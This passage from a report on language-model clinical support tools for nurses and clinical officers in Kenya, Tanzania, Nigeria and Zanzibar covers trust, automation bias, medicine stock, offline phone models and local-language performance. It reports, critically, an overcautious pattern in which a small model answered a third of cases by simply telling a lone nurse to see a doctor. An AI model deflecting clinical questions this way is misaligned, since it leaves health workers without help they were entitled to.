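Both findings are worrying for dispensaries, where a nurse working alone has fewer ways to check an answer than the Pakistani doctors did. However, reading a mammogram is very different from treating a child with a fever, so the size of the effect may differ in a dispensary.

There is also evidence that clinicians do not simply copy what the model writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes whether a chatbot had assisted the consultation. They did hardly better than chance, and found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans between consultations with and without it. The doctors in that trial therefore probably did not copy the chatbot wholesale, although the result would be the same if they had largely ignored it.

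### What makes clinicians trust the tool

Obong'o and colleagues held interviews and group discussions about trust with 42 Penda staff, including 26 clinical officers and four nurses. Seven described early fear or scepticism, including fear that the tool might replace them. Training, help from colleagues and improvements to the software gradually changed their minds. Over eight months in 2024, use of the button rose from 4% to 47% of visits.

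Staff lost some of that trust when they noticed mistakes about local care. They said the tool suggested medicines that are not stocked in Kenya and gave advice on dehydration and diabetes that differed from national guidelines. Four said it had misidentified a medicine, in one case identifying Zefcolin, a local cough syrup, as an antibiotic.

Staff can catch such mistakes because they know the products and the guidelines. They are less likely to notice when the model leaves out a diagnosis, which was the second most common harm in the record review. So their trust depends mainly on the errors they can see, which may not be the most dangerous. Correcting medicine names and adding national guidelines would make the tool more useful, but could also make staff less alert to the remaining errors.

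Many clinicians also trusted their own judgement and skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. Obong'o and colleagues conclude that overconfidence will limit any tool that works only when a clinician consults it. One nurse described a more careful approach, in which she and her colleagues made their own assessment before using AI Consult. They used it mostly in antenatal care and found it especially useful at that point because its answer depended on what they had entered.

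### Could staff lose their skills?

Over time, clinicians who rely on the software may get less practice at diagnosing patients, and then do worse when the power or network fails. Agweyu and colleagues warn of this risk in their trial report but did not measure it. The interview study did not examine dependence either.

The limited evidence from Penda suggests that staff learn from the tool. Korom and colleagues report that during the 2025 study, the share of visits in which clinicians with the tool triggered a red alert on their first attempt fell from 45% to 35%. Eight staff in the interview study also said the tool had taught them something.

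But those clinicians had the tool throughout, so the fall doesn't show how they would perform without it. They may also have learned to record what the software checks for, since a clinician can avoid some alerts just by entering a temperature and pulse. Better recording is useful, but it doesn't necessarily mean better diagnosis. Testing for lost skill requires taking the tool away, as the trial in Guizhou plans to do with some of its village doctors.

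The tool may also replace conversations between staff. Thirteen people in the interview study said it saved them the time of getting a second opinion from a colleague, and one described no longer having to go from room to room. Those conversations gave a second person the chance to catch a mistake and a junior clinician the chance to learn. The risk of losing them is greater in a health centre than in a small dispensary, where a nurse may work alone with no colleague to consult.

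### What "the clinician decides" protects against

A health worker is most likely to catch bad advice when it conflicts with something she can see or already knows. In one case from the record review, a clinician overrode an unsafe recommendation, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient. She is less likely to catch an error when she consults the tool because she doesn't know the answer, and very unlikely to when she has made the same mistake herself. For example, if she hasn't considered ectopic pregnancy and the model doesn't mention it, nothing on the screen prompts her to reconsider.

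Leaving the decision to the clinician also does not ensure that good advice is used. In the record review, clinicians kept a risky plan despite helpful guidance in 362 records, more than five times the number in which harmful advice reached the final note.

After Penda began coaching its staff, they left fewer red alerts unresolved, which makes coaching the best-supported way to get clinicians to use the model's advice. But Korom and colleagues measured whether clinicians cleared the alerts, not whether they rejected the wrong ones. A manager who ranks staff by how many alerts they clear gives them a reason to accept even the unsafe alerts, which are roughly one in 25. Coaches could avoid this by also praising clinicians who reject a bad alert and explain why.

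Running the check automatically means it also reaches clinicians who are too confident to request it. They may still not act on the result, as happened with some red alerts in the trial. Carefully chosen alert thresholds reduce unnecessary interruptions, but Penda did not compare different settings in a trial.

The evidence for measures against automation bias is weaker. AI Consult gives a reason with each alert, which should in principle help clinicians judge the alert. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Another measure is to have workers commit to a plan before they see the model's comments. The Kano CHEWs did this for every patient and still followed bad recommendations about as often as good ones, although the study had no comparison group that saw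 the advice first.

Training may help people use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, and notes that the benefits may be larger when doctors also get AI training. The large gain in Pakistan fits that pattern, but the studies used different doctors and cases. None of the trials described here randomly assigned the training, and none planted errors in advice to nurses, clinical officers or CHEWs.

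## What if the recommended medicine or test is not available?

A nurse can follow good advice only if her dispensary has the medicine or test it calls for. Surveys in Kenya and Tanzania show that dispensaries often lack these, particularly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure. A language model can't account for what a facility has in stock, or what the rules allow there, unless someone supplies that information.

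### What dispensaries have in stock

In its *Quality of Care Health Facility Assessment*, Kenya's Ministry of Health (2025) gave the country's facilities an average score of 41% for essential medicines in 2024, the lowest of the five areas it scored. County averages ranged from 77% in Mandera to 14% in Narok and Samburu. The ministry also found that, in the week before the visit, facilities had run out of a third of the 23 medicines checked, on average. The score of 41% suggests that more than half the medicines were missing. The stock-out figure is lower, possibly because it excludes medicines that a facility never stocks.

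Basic tests were easier to find. Kenyan dispensaries had 76% of them on average, and health centres had 74%. But 34% of health centres and hospitals with working laboratories had to interrupt services in late 2023 because equipment broke or reagents ran out.

Tanzania surveyed 628 facilities in October 2023. According to the *Service Availability and Readiness Assessment (SARA) 2023 Report* (Ministry of Health, 2024), dispensaries had on average 60% of the essential medicines and 63% of the basic tests on the survey's checklist. Health centres had 83% of the medicines and 88% of the tests. These figures can't be compared with Kenya's because the two surveys used different checklists.

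Averages also hide large differences between medicines, as the Tanzanian figures show:

| Medicine | Dispensaries with it | Health centres with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amoxicillin capsules or tablets (antibiotic) | 87% | 95% |
| Co-trimoxazole capsules or tablets (antibiotic) | 86% | 92% |
| Ceftriaxone injection (antibiotic) | 74% | 92% |
| Metformin (type 2 diabetes) | 40% | 88% |
| Salbutamol inhaler (asthma) | 28% | 64% |
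| Amlodipine or a similar medicine (high blood pressure) | 26% | 72% |
| Insulin | 5% | 41% |

A nurse in a Tanzanian dispensary can usually follow advice to give a common antibiotic, but usually can't follow advice to start amlodipine, a drug for high blood pressure. Much of the credit that the academic reviewers in Kano gave the model was for advice about that condition. The availability of tests varies just as widely: across all levels of care in Tanzania, 98% of facilities could test for malaria but only 43% could measure blood glucose.

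### How the rules tie medicines to levels of care

A medicine may also be missing because the dispensary isn't supposed to have it. The *Kenya Essential Medicines List 2023*, from the country's health ministry, gives for each medicine the lowest of six levels of care at which staff should use it. Tanzania's *The National Essential Medicines List (NEMLIT)* uses letters instead, with A for dispensaries, B and C for larger facilities, and S for specialist care. The level depends on more than how hard a medicine is to give. For example, baclofen, which treats muscle spasms, is in group S even though it is a tablet.

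Treatment guidelines give the medicine and dose for each illness. Tanzania's guidelines also include the essential medicines list and WHO's grouping of antibiotics, according to *Tanzania*, a country profile from the GHS Index, which rates countries' readiness for epidemics. A tool needs both the guidelines and information about which medicines are available at the facility, because the right medicine for an illness may not be available there.

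The model also needs the right edition of the national essential medicines list. Tanzania's 2023 survey took its checklist from the 2017 edition. Governments revise these lists every few years, so each answer should show which edition it relies on. Many staff can't easily check the list themselves. Only 6% of Kenyan facilities had all four of the pharmacy reference documents that assessors looked for, one of which was the essential medicines list. A searchable copy on a phone would help even without a language model.

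### Access, Watch and Reserve

The World Health Organization (WHO) sorts antibiotics into three groups to slow the spread of drug-resistant infections:

- **Access** antibiotics treat many common infections with a relatively low risk of resistance, so clinics should have them widely available. WHO's entry for *Amoxicillin* puts it in this group.
- **Watch** antibiotics, such as ceftriaxone, carry a higher risk of resistance. Clinicians should keep them for particular infections.
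- **Reserve** antibiotics are a last resort for infections that resist other treatment.

The groups do not rank antibiotics by strength or determine who may prescribe them. Nearly three-quarters of Tanzanian dispensaries had ceftriaxone, a Watch antibiotic. If amoxicillin runs out and ceftriaxone does not, a tool that recommends whatever is in stock will recommend a Watch antibiotic for children with ordinary infections.

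### Four reasons a patient may go without

An instruction such as "recommend only locally available medicines" is too vague, because a medicine can be unavailable for four reasons, each of which requires different information and a different response.

| Problem | What the tool must know | Sensible response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The medicine is out of stock | Today's stock, by form and strength | Another form of the same medicine, the guideline's second choice, or a nearby facility that has it |
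| The national list doesn't allow it at this level | The facility's level and the current list | A treatment the list allows here, or referral |
| The worker may not prescribe it | The worker's cadre and legal powers | A call to someone who may prescribe it |
| The patient can't pay | Local prices and the patient's insurance | A cheaper equivalent, a free supply, or advice on which medicine matters most |

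A tool that confuses these problems gives bad advice. Telling a nurse to order more of a medicine won't help if her dispensary isn't allowed to stock it. And a nurse in Tanzania isn't allowed to prescribe alone, even if the medicine is in stock.

Cost is the hardest problem for software to detect. The Standard's *Why access to affordable drugs holds the key to achieving UHC* cites a 2019 study in which medicines made up as much as 60% of healthcare costs in developing countries, and notes that Kenyan patients pay even for medicines that are available. R4D's *Systems for Financing Health Products* describes patients' own payments as one of several sources of money for medicines in Tanzania. Neither the stock record nor the clinical note shows that a mother can afford only two days of a longer course, so the tool should prompt the nurse to ask her.

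### A child with pneumonia and no amoxicillin

The two-year-old boy from the earlier example, at a Kenyan dispensary, weighs 11 kilograms and has a cough and fast breathing, which suggest pneumonia. If the national guideline calls for amoxicillin tablets that dissolve in water and the nurse has none, a reply such as "use a suitable alternative antibiotic or refer" is correct but leaves her with the difficult decisions about which antibiotic to give, at what dose, and whether to refer him.

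A safe reply first establishes whether the patient can stay at the dispensary. Anyone with a danger sign needs a hospital, whatever the dispensary has in stock.

If he can stay, the nurse should check whether she has amoxicillin in another form. WHO's list also includes a powder for making syrup, in strengths of 125 mg and 250 mg per 5 ml. If she has either one, she can use the same medicine but needs a new calculation. If the guideline's dose is *d* milligrams per kilogram, the boy, who weighs 11 kg, needs 11*d* milligrams each time. The weaker syrup contains 25 mg per millilitre and the stronger contains 50 mg, so the volume is 11*d*/25 or 11*d*/50 millilitres. If the tool calculates for the wrong strength, he gets double or half the right dose.

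The value of *d* must come from the national guideline for pneumonia, because an antibiotic's dose can vary by illness and country. If the guideline gives a table of weight bands instead of a formula, the tool should use the table. Ordinary software should do the arithmetic, and the reply should show the weight, the strength and the guideline passage so the nurse can check them.

If the nurse has no amoxicillin in any form, the tool should suggest a substitute only if the guideline recommends it for pneumonia in a child of his age, the national list allows it in a dispensary, and she has the authority to give it. She also needs to have it in a form he can swallow, have enough for the whole course, and know whether he has any allergies. If nothing in stock meets all these conditions, the tool should advise getting the right medicine quickly from another facility or referring him, rather than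 giving him whatever else is available.

The referral rule also has to work with the equipment the facility has. Only 58% of the Kenyan facilities that offer emergency care had a pulse oximeter, the clip that measures oxygen in the blood. A nurse in the rest couldn't apply a rule based only on oxygen level, so the reply needs signs that she can see or count. Only 69% of these facilities had access to an ambulance and 33% had medical oxygen, so the reply should also include what to do while the family finds transport. If the boy goes home, it should include when he must return for another check and which signs mean he should return sooner.

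### What reviewers found in Kenya

In the safety review of AI Consult's button version, Agweyu and colleagues write that inappropriate advice was often poorly suited to Kenyan primary care. The model suggested tests that the clinics couldn't do and medicines that weren't on local lists. The developers had not yet given it Kenyan guidelines.

Of the 1,469 cases, reviewers found 316 in which the record showed a constraint that required the model to adapt, and 1,153 in which it did not. The model adapted fully in 309 of the 316 (98%), and its replies in the other seven did not suit the patient's circumstances or the available resources. This suggests that the model adapts well when the record includes a constraint. The scores don't show how it responds when a medicine or test is unavailable and nobody has recorded that, which is the more likely situation in a dispensary.

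Inappropriate medicines were the most common problem in the harmful replies, and reviewers may also have counted some off-list medicines among them. Penda's clinics are well supplied, so the same model would probably have suggested more unavailable treatments in a rural public dispensary.

### Did the trial change prescribing or costs?

Instructions steered the later, automatic version towards national guidelines, but Agweyu and colleagues found no clear effect on prescribing. The odds ratio was 0.86 for correct antibiotic use (95% interval 0.48 to 1.55) and 0.76 for incorrect antimalarial prescribing (0.17 to 3.43). Both intervals include substantial improvement and substantial worsening.

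Spending on antibiotics was lower with AI Consult, averaging US$3.71 per patient compared with $3.85 without it. The adjusted difference was $0.15 (95% interval $0.04 to $0.25). After subtracting the model's cost of $0.04 per patient, the saving was about $0.11.

That is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers added the cost analysis after the trial and compared several types of medicine without correcting for the number of comparisons, so a difference in one type could be due to chance. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics while prescribing appropriately about as often as before. Lower costs don't show whether officers moved from Watch to Access antibiotics.

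The $0.04 covers only the model's processing, not the software, record system, training or support. The button version cost half a cent per visit. The automatic version costs about eight times as much, probably because its check runs several times in each consultation. Where patients pay for medicines, they may get the saving while the clinic pays for the model.

### Drug knowledge was the smaller problem in Britain

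A British study suggests that giving the model a better drug reference would fix only a minority of its mistakes. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, gave patient records from north-west England to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and asked it to find unsafe prescribing. The model had no drug reference. A clinician then judged its answers for 277 patients.

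It flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, but its answer was fully correct for only 130 of the 277 patients (47%). The researchers sorted 178 failures by cause:

| Cause | Failures |
| --- | --- |
| Too much confidence when information was uncertain or missing | 51 |
| Guideline applied without adjusting for the patient | 49 |
| Misunderstanding of how British care works | 30 |
| Wrong facts about medicines or guidelines | 25 |
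| Right goal, but unsafe steps to reach it | 23 |

The model's failures involved context in 153 cases and facts in only 25. In one case, a woman took two strengths of ramipril, a blood pressure medicine, because no single tablet contained her dose of 3.75 mg. The model treated this as an accidental duplicate and recommended stopping one. In another, it correctly flagged a contraceptive as unsuitable but advised stopping it before arranging a replacement.

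Unlike the feverish children seen in a dispensary, many of these patients were older and took several medicines. The clinician also saw the model's answers before judging them, which probably made the model look better than it was. The records contained only coded entries, with nothing about what the patient wanted from treatment, so some of the model's apparent failures to consider context may have been due to missing information.

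If that last possibility is correct, developers can help by supplying the missing information, but a list of medicines would not be enough. The model was also inconsistent. When it found no problem in a patient's record, it reported a problem in about 37% of repeat runs on the same record. Newer models may be more consistent, but a clinic should test a tool on repeated cases before relying on it to check prescriptions.

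### Could a model help the person handing over the medicine?

Dispensing staff check the dose, look for harmful interactions, write the label and explain how to take the medicine. Kenya's Ministry of Health reports that many of the country's dispensaries and health centres have no pharmacist or pharmaceutical technologist, so a second check could be valuable.

The Penda safety review gives some indirect support. Reviewers found incorrect or unsafe doses in 61 of the clinicians' first notes, but in only six of the model's replies. One clinician corrected a two-year-old's dose of cetirizine, an allergy medicine, because of the model's reply. But Agweyu and colleagues do not report how many of the 61 dosing errors the model caught, and the clinicians were prescribing, not dispensing. The Penda and Kano studies did not test whether advice helps the person at the dispensary window.

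The four tasks need different software. A rule-based tool can look up doses and known interactions in a table. A language model is more useful for explaining "twice daily for five days" in words a parent understands. The software should still copy the numbers directly from the prescription, because a parent can't spot a wrong dose on a label and the nurse won't see the bottle again.

### Connecting advice to the stock record

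The simplest method is to write a fixed list of what the clinic has into the model's instructions, as the Kano researchers did for laboratory tests. This works for things that rarely change, such as whether the clinic has an X-ray machine, but not for medicine stocks, which change every day.

A fuller design keeps the national list, the facility's details and the current stock outside the model. When a nurse enters a case, the software retrieves the guideline passage, removes treatments that her facility or cadre may not use, and marks which of the rest are in stock. The model then explains the options, and a final check blocks any medicine that is not on the approved list. The guideline should set the order of choices, because ranking by stock could lead the tool to recommend ceftriaxone just because it is available.

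This depends on good stock records. Tanzania is expanding its electronic system for tracking medical supplies, according to R4D. In Kenya, assessors found that staff often kept stock cards poorly and rarely used digital ordering.

Even a fairly accurate stock record can mislead. Suppose 1,000 dispensaries each treat a child who needs amoxicillin, 870 of them have it, in line with the Tanzanian survey, and one stock record in ten is wrong.

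| | Record shows amoxicillin | Record shows none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the shelf | 783 | 87 |
| Not on the shelf | 13 | 117 |

Of the 204 dispensaries recorded as having no amoxicillin, 87 (43%) actually have it. If a tool relied on the record, children who need amoxicillin at those 87 dispensaries would get a second-choice antibiotic or an unnecessary referral. This is easy to fix. Before suggesting a substitute, the tool should show the date of the last stock count and ask the nurse to check the shelf. Her answer can also be used to correct the record.

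The opposite error is to recommend a medicine that is out of stock, as happens with amoxicillin in 13 dispensaries. If the tool's first reply also gives the guideline's second choice and its dose, the nurse can continue without consulting the tool again.

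## Do the tools work in local languages and without a connection?

Large models on remote servers answer medical questions well in some African languages, and small models can answer in English on a phone with no connection. A nurse who needs to work offline in a local language such as Hausa has much weaker options. In the one study of this combination, small models that did well in English often gave useless or harmful answers in Hausa.

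### Why a phone can hold only a small model

A language model consists mainly of parameters, which are numbers set during training and used to calculate the next word. Models with more parameters usually answer better but need more memory and faster chips, so the strongest ones run on servers. A phone with 6 GB of memory can run a model of about four billion parameters, but only if the model is compressed by storing each parameter less precisely. Using 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 reduces the file to about a quarter of its size.

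MAM-AI, the offline assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, uses a compressed model of this size. Ren Yi, who developed the current version at the Swiss university EPFL, compared models of different sizes on 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses. Another language model scored the answers. *MAM-AI* reports what share of the key facts on an expert's list each model's answers included, and how many answers could cause harm.

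| Parameters | Key facts included | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion | 27% | 26% |
| 4 billion | 33% | 16% |
| About 30 billion | Up to 47% | 6% to 9% |

Without compression, the four-billion-parameter model included 32% of the key facts and gave harmful answers in 15% of cases, almost the same as the compressed version. Most of the loss therefore comes from the model's small size.

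### From a question to a cited answer

A nurse might ask MAM-AI how to treat severe nausea in a 20-year-old woman in her second trimester. A small program first turns the question into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The phone already stores such a list for each of 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents, mainly from the World Health Organization, British organisations and Tanzania. The app retrieves the three passages whose lists are closest to the question's and gives them to the language model with the question. The model then writes an answer with numbered citations that the nurse can check.

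When Ren Yi entered this question, the app found a passage on managing severe vomiting, and the answer named several suitable medicines and tests. Ren Yi then changed "severe nausea" to the more precise medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum". This time the app found a general passage on treatment, a definition and an exercise from a student textbook. The new answer was less useful because it recommended "an antiemetic" (a medicine for vomiting) without naming one.

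A full answer took a median of 43 seconds on a high-end tablet's main processor, or 19 seconds on its graphics chip. Cheaper devices may take about twice as long. Ren Yi measured these times before changing the instructions in a way that makes answers longer, so nurses should expect a longer wait.

### Choosing the less helpful model

Ren Yi could choose between two Google models of about the same size, Gemma 4 and Gemma 3n. The table compares their results on the Kenyan cases, with retrieval switched on, with those of Qwen3.5, a server model about 100 times larger. "Dangerous" answers would harm a patient if the nurse followed them.

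| Model and instructions | Key facts included | "See a doctor" replies | Potentially harmful | Dangerous, out of 312 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4, original | 14% | 33% | 13% | 0 |
| Gemma 4, new | 28% | 3% | 16% | 1 |
| Gemma 3n, original | 30% | 2% | 24% | 4 |
| Gemma 3n, new | 35% | 1% | 31% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5, new | 42% | 0% | 13% | 0 |

Under its original instructions, Gemma 4 answered 33% of the cases by telling the nurse to see a doctor, which is little help where there is no doctor. The new instructions say that the user is a clinician and that the model should give the first steps of treatment before advising referral. They also let it name standard medicines and doses, with a reminder to check them locally. With these instructions, "see a doctor" replies fell to 3% and the share of key facts in its answers doubled, but the number of potentially harmful answers rose from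 40 to 49.

Gemma 3n was more helpful but made worse mistakes. It recommended about a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for an adult with syphilis. For a jaundiced newborn with an infection, it recommended ceftriaxone, which can cause brain damage in such babies. In a separate test, Ren Yi gave each model the correct passages for 2,989 questions. With the new instructions, Gemma 3n contradicted the passages or added unsupported claims in 6.5% of answers, compared with 3.3% for Gemma 4.

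Ren Yi chose Gemma 4, a sensible choice for a nurse working alone, who can see that an answer is vague but may not notice a wrong dose. But Gemma 4 leaves out most of the key facts, and about one in six of its answers is potentially harmful. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged that the one Gemma 4 answer labelled "dangerous" was not dangerous. Still, zero dangerous answers in 312 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2%, or about one every two days at 40 questions a day.

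### Why retrieval did not improve the answers

With the new instructions, Gemma 4 included 33% of the key facts without retrieval and 28% with it. The rate of harmful answers was about the same. Better search software found more relevant passages, but the answers did not improve.

One reason is that the small model tends to repeat the passages it receives, so if a passage covers only part of a treatment, the answer may too. A larger model can fill the gap from its training, although retrieval also lowered the larger models' scores, perhaps because the passages led them away from correct answers they would otherwise have given. The document collection had at least one relevant passage for 96.5% of the Kenyan questions, but the three passages the app chose were often on the right topic without the detail a nurse would need. Ren Yi also found 16 cases of conflicting advice in the collection.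 For example, one source recommends repeating emergency contraception if the woman vomits within three hours, and another within two.

MAM-AI has no reliable way to detect when it has found nothing useful and should warn the nurse or decline to answer. Ren Yi tried using the similarity between question and passage as a warning signal, but no cut-off kept most of the good passages while removing most of the bad ones.

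Ren Yi kept retrieval because nurses can check the sources and local protocols may contain facts the model lacks. Those are good reasons, but a citation shows only where a statement came from. In the second nausea example, the citations were genuine but the answer was too vague to use.

### Can one model judge another?

Every score for MAM-AI's answers came from a language model. Before relying on one, Ren Yi compared five candidate models' marks with doctors' marks on 6,853 items from OpenAI's HealthBench test. Marking an item means deciding whether an answer meets one criterion, such as mentioning an urgent referral.

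| Judge | Agreement with doctors overall | Agreement when doctors marked "met" | Agreement when doctors marked "not met" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b, the one chosen | 82% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 72% | 70% | 82% |
| A program that always answers "met" | 85% | 100% | 0% |

The overall figure is misleading because a program that approves everything scores higher than either judge. The last column matters most for safety. It shows that the chosen judge approved about a third of the items that doctors had failed. GPT-5 missed fewer failures but raised more false alarms. A strict judge may be better for a safety check, since a doctor can review the answers it flags.

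This comparison also did not test the harm ratings in the earlier tables, and no clinician has checked MAM-AI's own answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between models and experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely between tasks.

Language models used as judges may agree less with people when scoring answers in languages other than English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4o's agreement with people ranged from moderate to almost none, and was weaker in some languages with little training text. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 0.68 in Swahili and 0.44 in English on the same 30 HealthBench questions, but medical experts scored the Swahili answers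 and GPT-5.5 scored the English ones. The model probably does not give better advice in Swahili, so most of the gap likely comes from the difference in judges.

### What happened in Hausa

MAM-AI works only in English, although its intended users speak Swahili. Ren Yi withdrew an earlier bilingual version because nobody had tested it in Swahili. Nurses have never used MAM-AI in care because a funding delay prevented the planned field test.

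A Nigerian study suggests that withdrawing the bilingual version was wise. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa. One was whether a patient who feels well after two months can stop tuberculosis treatment. The correct answer is no, because stopping early encourages drug resistance. They tested five models with four to nine billion parameters, which run without a connection, and one frontier model (one of the most capable available), which runs on Google's servers. A correct answer scored 2, a partially correct one 1, a wrong or unusable one 0 and a harmful one -1.

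| Models and questions | English | Hausa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five small models, all questions | 1.57 | -0.03 |
| Frontier model, questions it answered | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Five small models, tuberculosis only (calculated) | 1.60 | 0.05 |

The small models gave 120 of the study's 128 answers, so the frontier model's scores rest on only eight, because many of its requests failed. The published averages for each disease add up only if those eight answers were to the four tuberculosis questions in each language. On the same four questions, the small models' scores fell from 1.60 to 0.05, so the gap is still large. But the study has no evidence about how the frontier model handles malaria or sickle cell disease in Hausa.

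Among the small models, MedGemma 4B, which Google adapted for medicine, returned nothing for most Hausa questions, and Llama 3.1 8B sometimes answered in Swahili. A nurse would notice either problem, but fluent, wrong advice is harder to catch.

Two Hausa speakers without clinical training scored the answers. They agreed well on correctness but poorly on harm, mainly because they disagreed on whether a useless reply to an emergency counts as harmful. Depending on how Gabriel and colleagues settled those cases, 25% or 38% of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful, compared with 5% in English. Gabriel and colleagues did not identify which editions of the Nigerian guidelines they used. The small models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

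Larger studies also find that models perform worse in local languages, though how much worse depends on the language. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions and found accuracy 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. The models also differed from one another much more in those languages, and medical models were not reliably more stable. The large models in Rwanda scored only 0.15 points lower out of 5 in Kinyarwanda. A good result in English or even Swahili is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will perform in Hausa.

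### When local training makes a model less safe

Developers can also try to improve a small model by training it further on local questions and answers. HelpMum, a Nigerian maternal health organisation, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, producing one model for vaccination and another for maternal health. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) compared each new model with the original by giving both the same 100 questions on the new model's subject. Two doctors, who did not know which model had written each answer, rated the answers and flagged problems.

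| | Vaccination: original | Vaccination: retrained | Maternal health: original | Maternal health: retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall rating, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.07 | 4.27 |
| Safety concerns | 3 | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| All problems flagged | 13 | 38 | 14 | 7 |

About two-thirds of the safety concerns with the retrained vaccination model involved keeping vaccines cold. A nurse who follows bad advice on this could give children vaccines that no longer work.

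Ajibade and colleagues think the training material explains the difference between the vaccination and maternal health results. GPT-4o generated about 89% of the 9,000 vaccination examples from web pages, and no clinician wrote any of them. Clinicians prepared about a third of the 36,000 maternal health examples. Their explanation is plausible, but the two sets also differed in size and subject, so the study can't isolate the cause. Both doctors worked for HelpMum and were co-authors, which could have favoured the new models. This makes the bad vaccination result more convincing than the good maternal one.

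The doctors gave the two vaccination models almost equal overall preference scores, 4.16 for the new one and 4.14 for the original. These scores alone would not have revealed a fivefold rise in safety concerns.

### Speech that mixes languages

A voice tool has to work for health workers who use English medical terms in local-language sentences, but speech recognition software handles such mixtures badly. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) tested five systems on recordings of people switching between an African language and English. It measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

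| Main language | Best system | Worst system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kinyarwanda | 31% | 60% |
| Hausa | 32% | 46% |
| Swahili | 34% | 43% |
| Yoruba | 46% | 90% |

The recordings came from online videos and podcasts, not clinics. Error rates in a clinic could well be higher, because there is background noise such as crying babies and because the researchers told each system the main language in advance. The three researchers work for Intron Health, which makes the system with the best average result.

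Speech recognition can look much more accurate when it is tested in a single language. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) reports error rates of about 7% for the best systems on conversational Swahili. Across all languages, Intron's own system had an error rate of 16% on health topics and 20% on sentences containing numbers. A buyer should ask which recordings a company used in its tests, and try the software on local staff talking about patients.

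The error rate also treats all words alike. In one Swahili recording, a system left out the English words "plaster work" all three times and produced a fluent sentence without them. A nurse could easily overlook such a gap if the missing words were "amoxicillin" or "no convulsions". Jiang, Guo and colleagues found in *Beyond WER* (2026) that small noises can reverse the clinical meaning of a transcript while barely changing its error rate.

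Speech recognition errors in local languages have already caused confusion in testing. PATH's *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes a health worker in India who asked a chatbot about vomiting in pregnancy, using the Telugu word "vanthulu". The software recognised the word as "panthulu", and the chatbot replied about vaginal discharge.

A voice tool should therefore show or read back its transcript before it gives advice, so that the nurse can check medicines, numbers and words such as "no". Typing the weight and dose would be safer than dictating them.

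### Power, heat and data

Health workers often use their own phones. PATH describes a survey of more than 800 clinicians in 90 countries, in which over 90% used a smartphone for work but only about a quarter had a device set aside for clinical use. MAM-AI needs at least 6 GB of memory and about 4.5 GB of free storage, which many cheap phones lack.

Running a model also drains the battery and heats the phone. *MNN-AECS* (2025) reports processor temperatures up to 80°C. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), phones slowed down when they answered one request after another. A nurse who asks a question every few minutes would give the phone more time to cool, but Ren Yi has not measured battery use or heat over a shift.

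*Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) suggests that an app could switch to a smaller model when the phone gets hot. This could be dangerous for medical advice, since in Ren Yi's tests, going from four billion parameters to two billion raised the share of harmful answers from 16% to 26%. An app that switches models should at least tell the nurse, and its developers should test the smaller model separately.

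The risk that the network will be down when a patient needs help is a better reason to work offline than saving data. If a typed question and its answer use 50 kilobytes, downloading the 4.3 GB of files that MAM-AI needs would use as much data as about 86,000 exchanges with a server, or several years of use at 40 a day. Staff can avoid the download by copying the files from a memory card. CHEWA, the Nigerian telephone service, is a compromise because it needs only a phone signal.

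### When the tool fails in mid-consultation

PATH calls for trials of offline tools but gives no procedure for a failure while a patient is in the room. A clinic could adopt a simple one:

1. Check for danger signs. If there are any, start emergency care and referral without waiting for the tool.
2. Discard a partial answer, because the missing part may contain a warning or a maximum dose.
3. Treat a blank screen as "not checked". The absence of a warning could just mean that the network is down.
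4. Continue with the printed national guideline, and phone a supervisor if the decision is still unclear.
5. Write down that the tool failed and how to reach the patient, in case a later check finds something serious.

This works only if the nurse can manage without the tool, so she should examine the patient and form a plan before consulting it. Clinics should also practise the procedure, as they would for a power cut during a delivery.

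### Which safety results carry over to a phone?

Test results for a small model on a server seem to hold when the model runs on a phone. Ren Yi put the same Kenyan questions to Gemma 4 on a tablet and on a server, and 19% of the tablet's answers were harmful, compared with 21% of the server's. Developers can therefore do most of their testing on a server and check a sample on the phones staff will use. This evidence comes from one tablet and questions in English.

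Results for a large model do not carry over to a small one. The high scores in Kenya and Rwanda, the modest loss in Kinyarwanda and the AI Consult trial's finding of no attributed harm all came from models far too large to run on a phone. A phone model should be tested separately in the language that staff will use, and tested again after any further training. If staff will speak to it, the test should start with recordings of their speech.

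Findings about how staff use the tools may carry over better to offline tools, because a nurse can overlook a warning from any system. Coaching would probably help with an offline tool too, although staff may lose patience with one that takes 43 seconds to answer. Small models probably also share the weaknesses of large ones. They too lack information about supplies that are out of stock or a breathing rate that nobody counted, and they are less able to make up for a poor question.

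## Which tasks suit which level of care?

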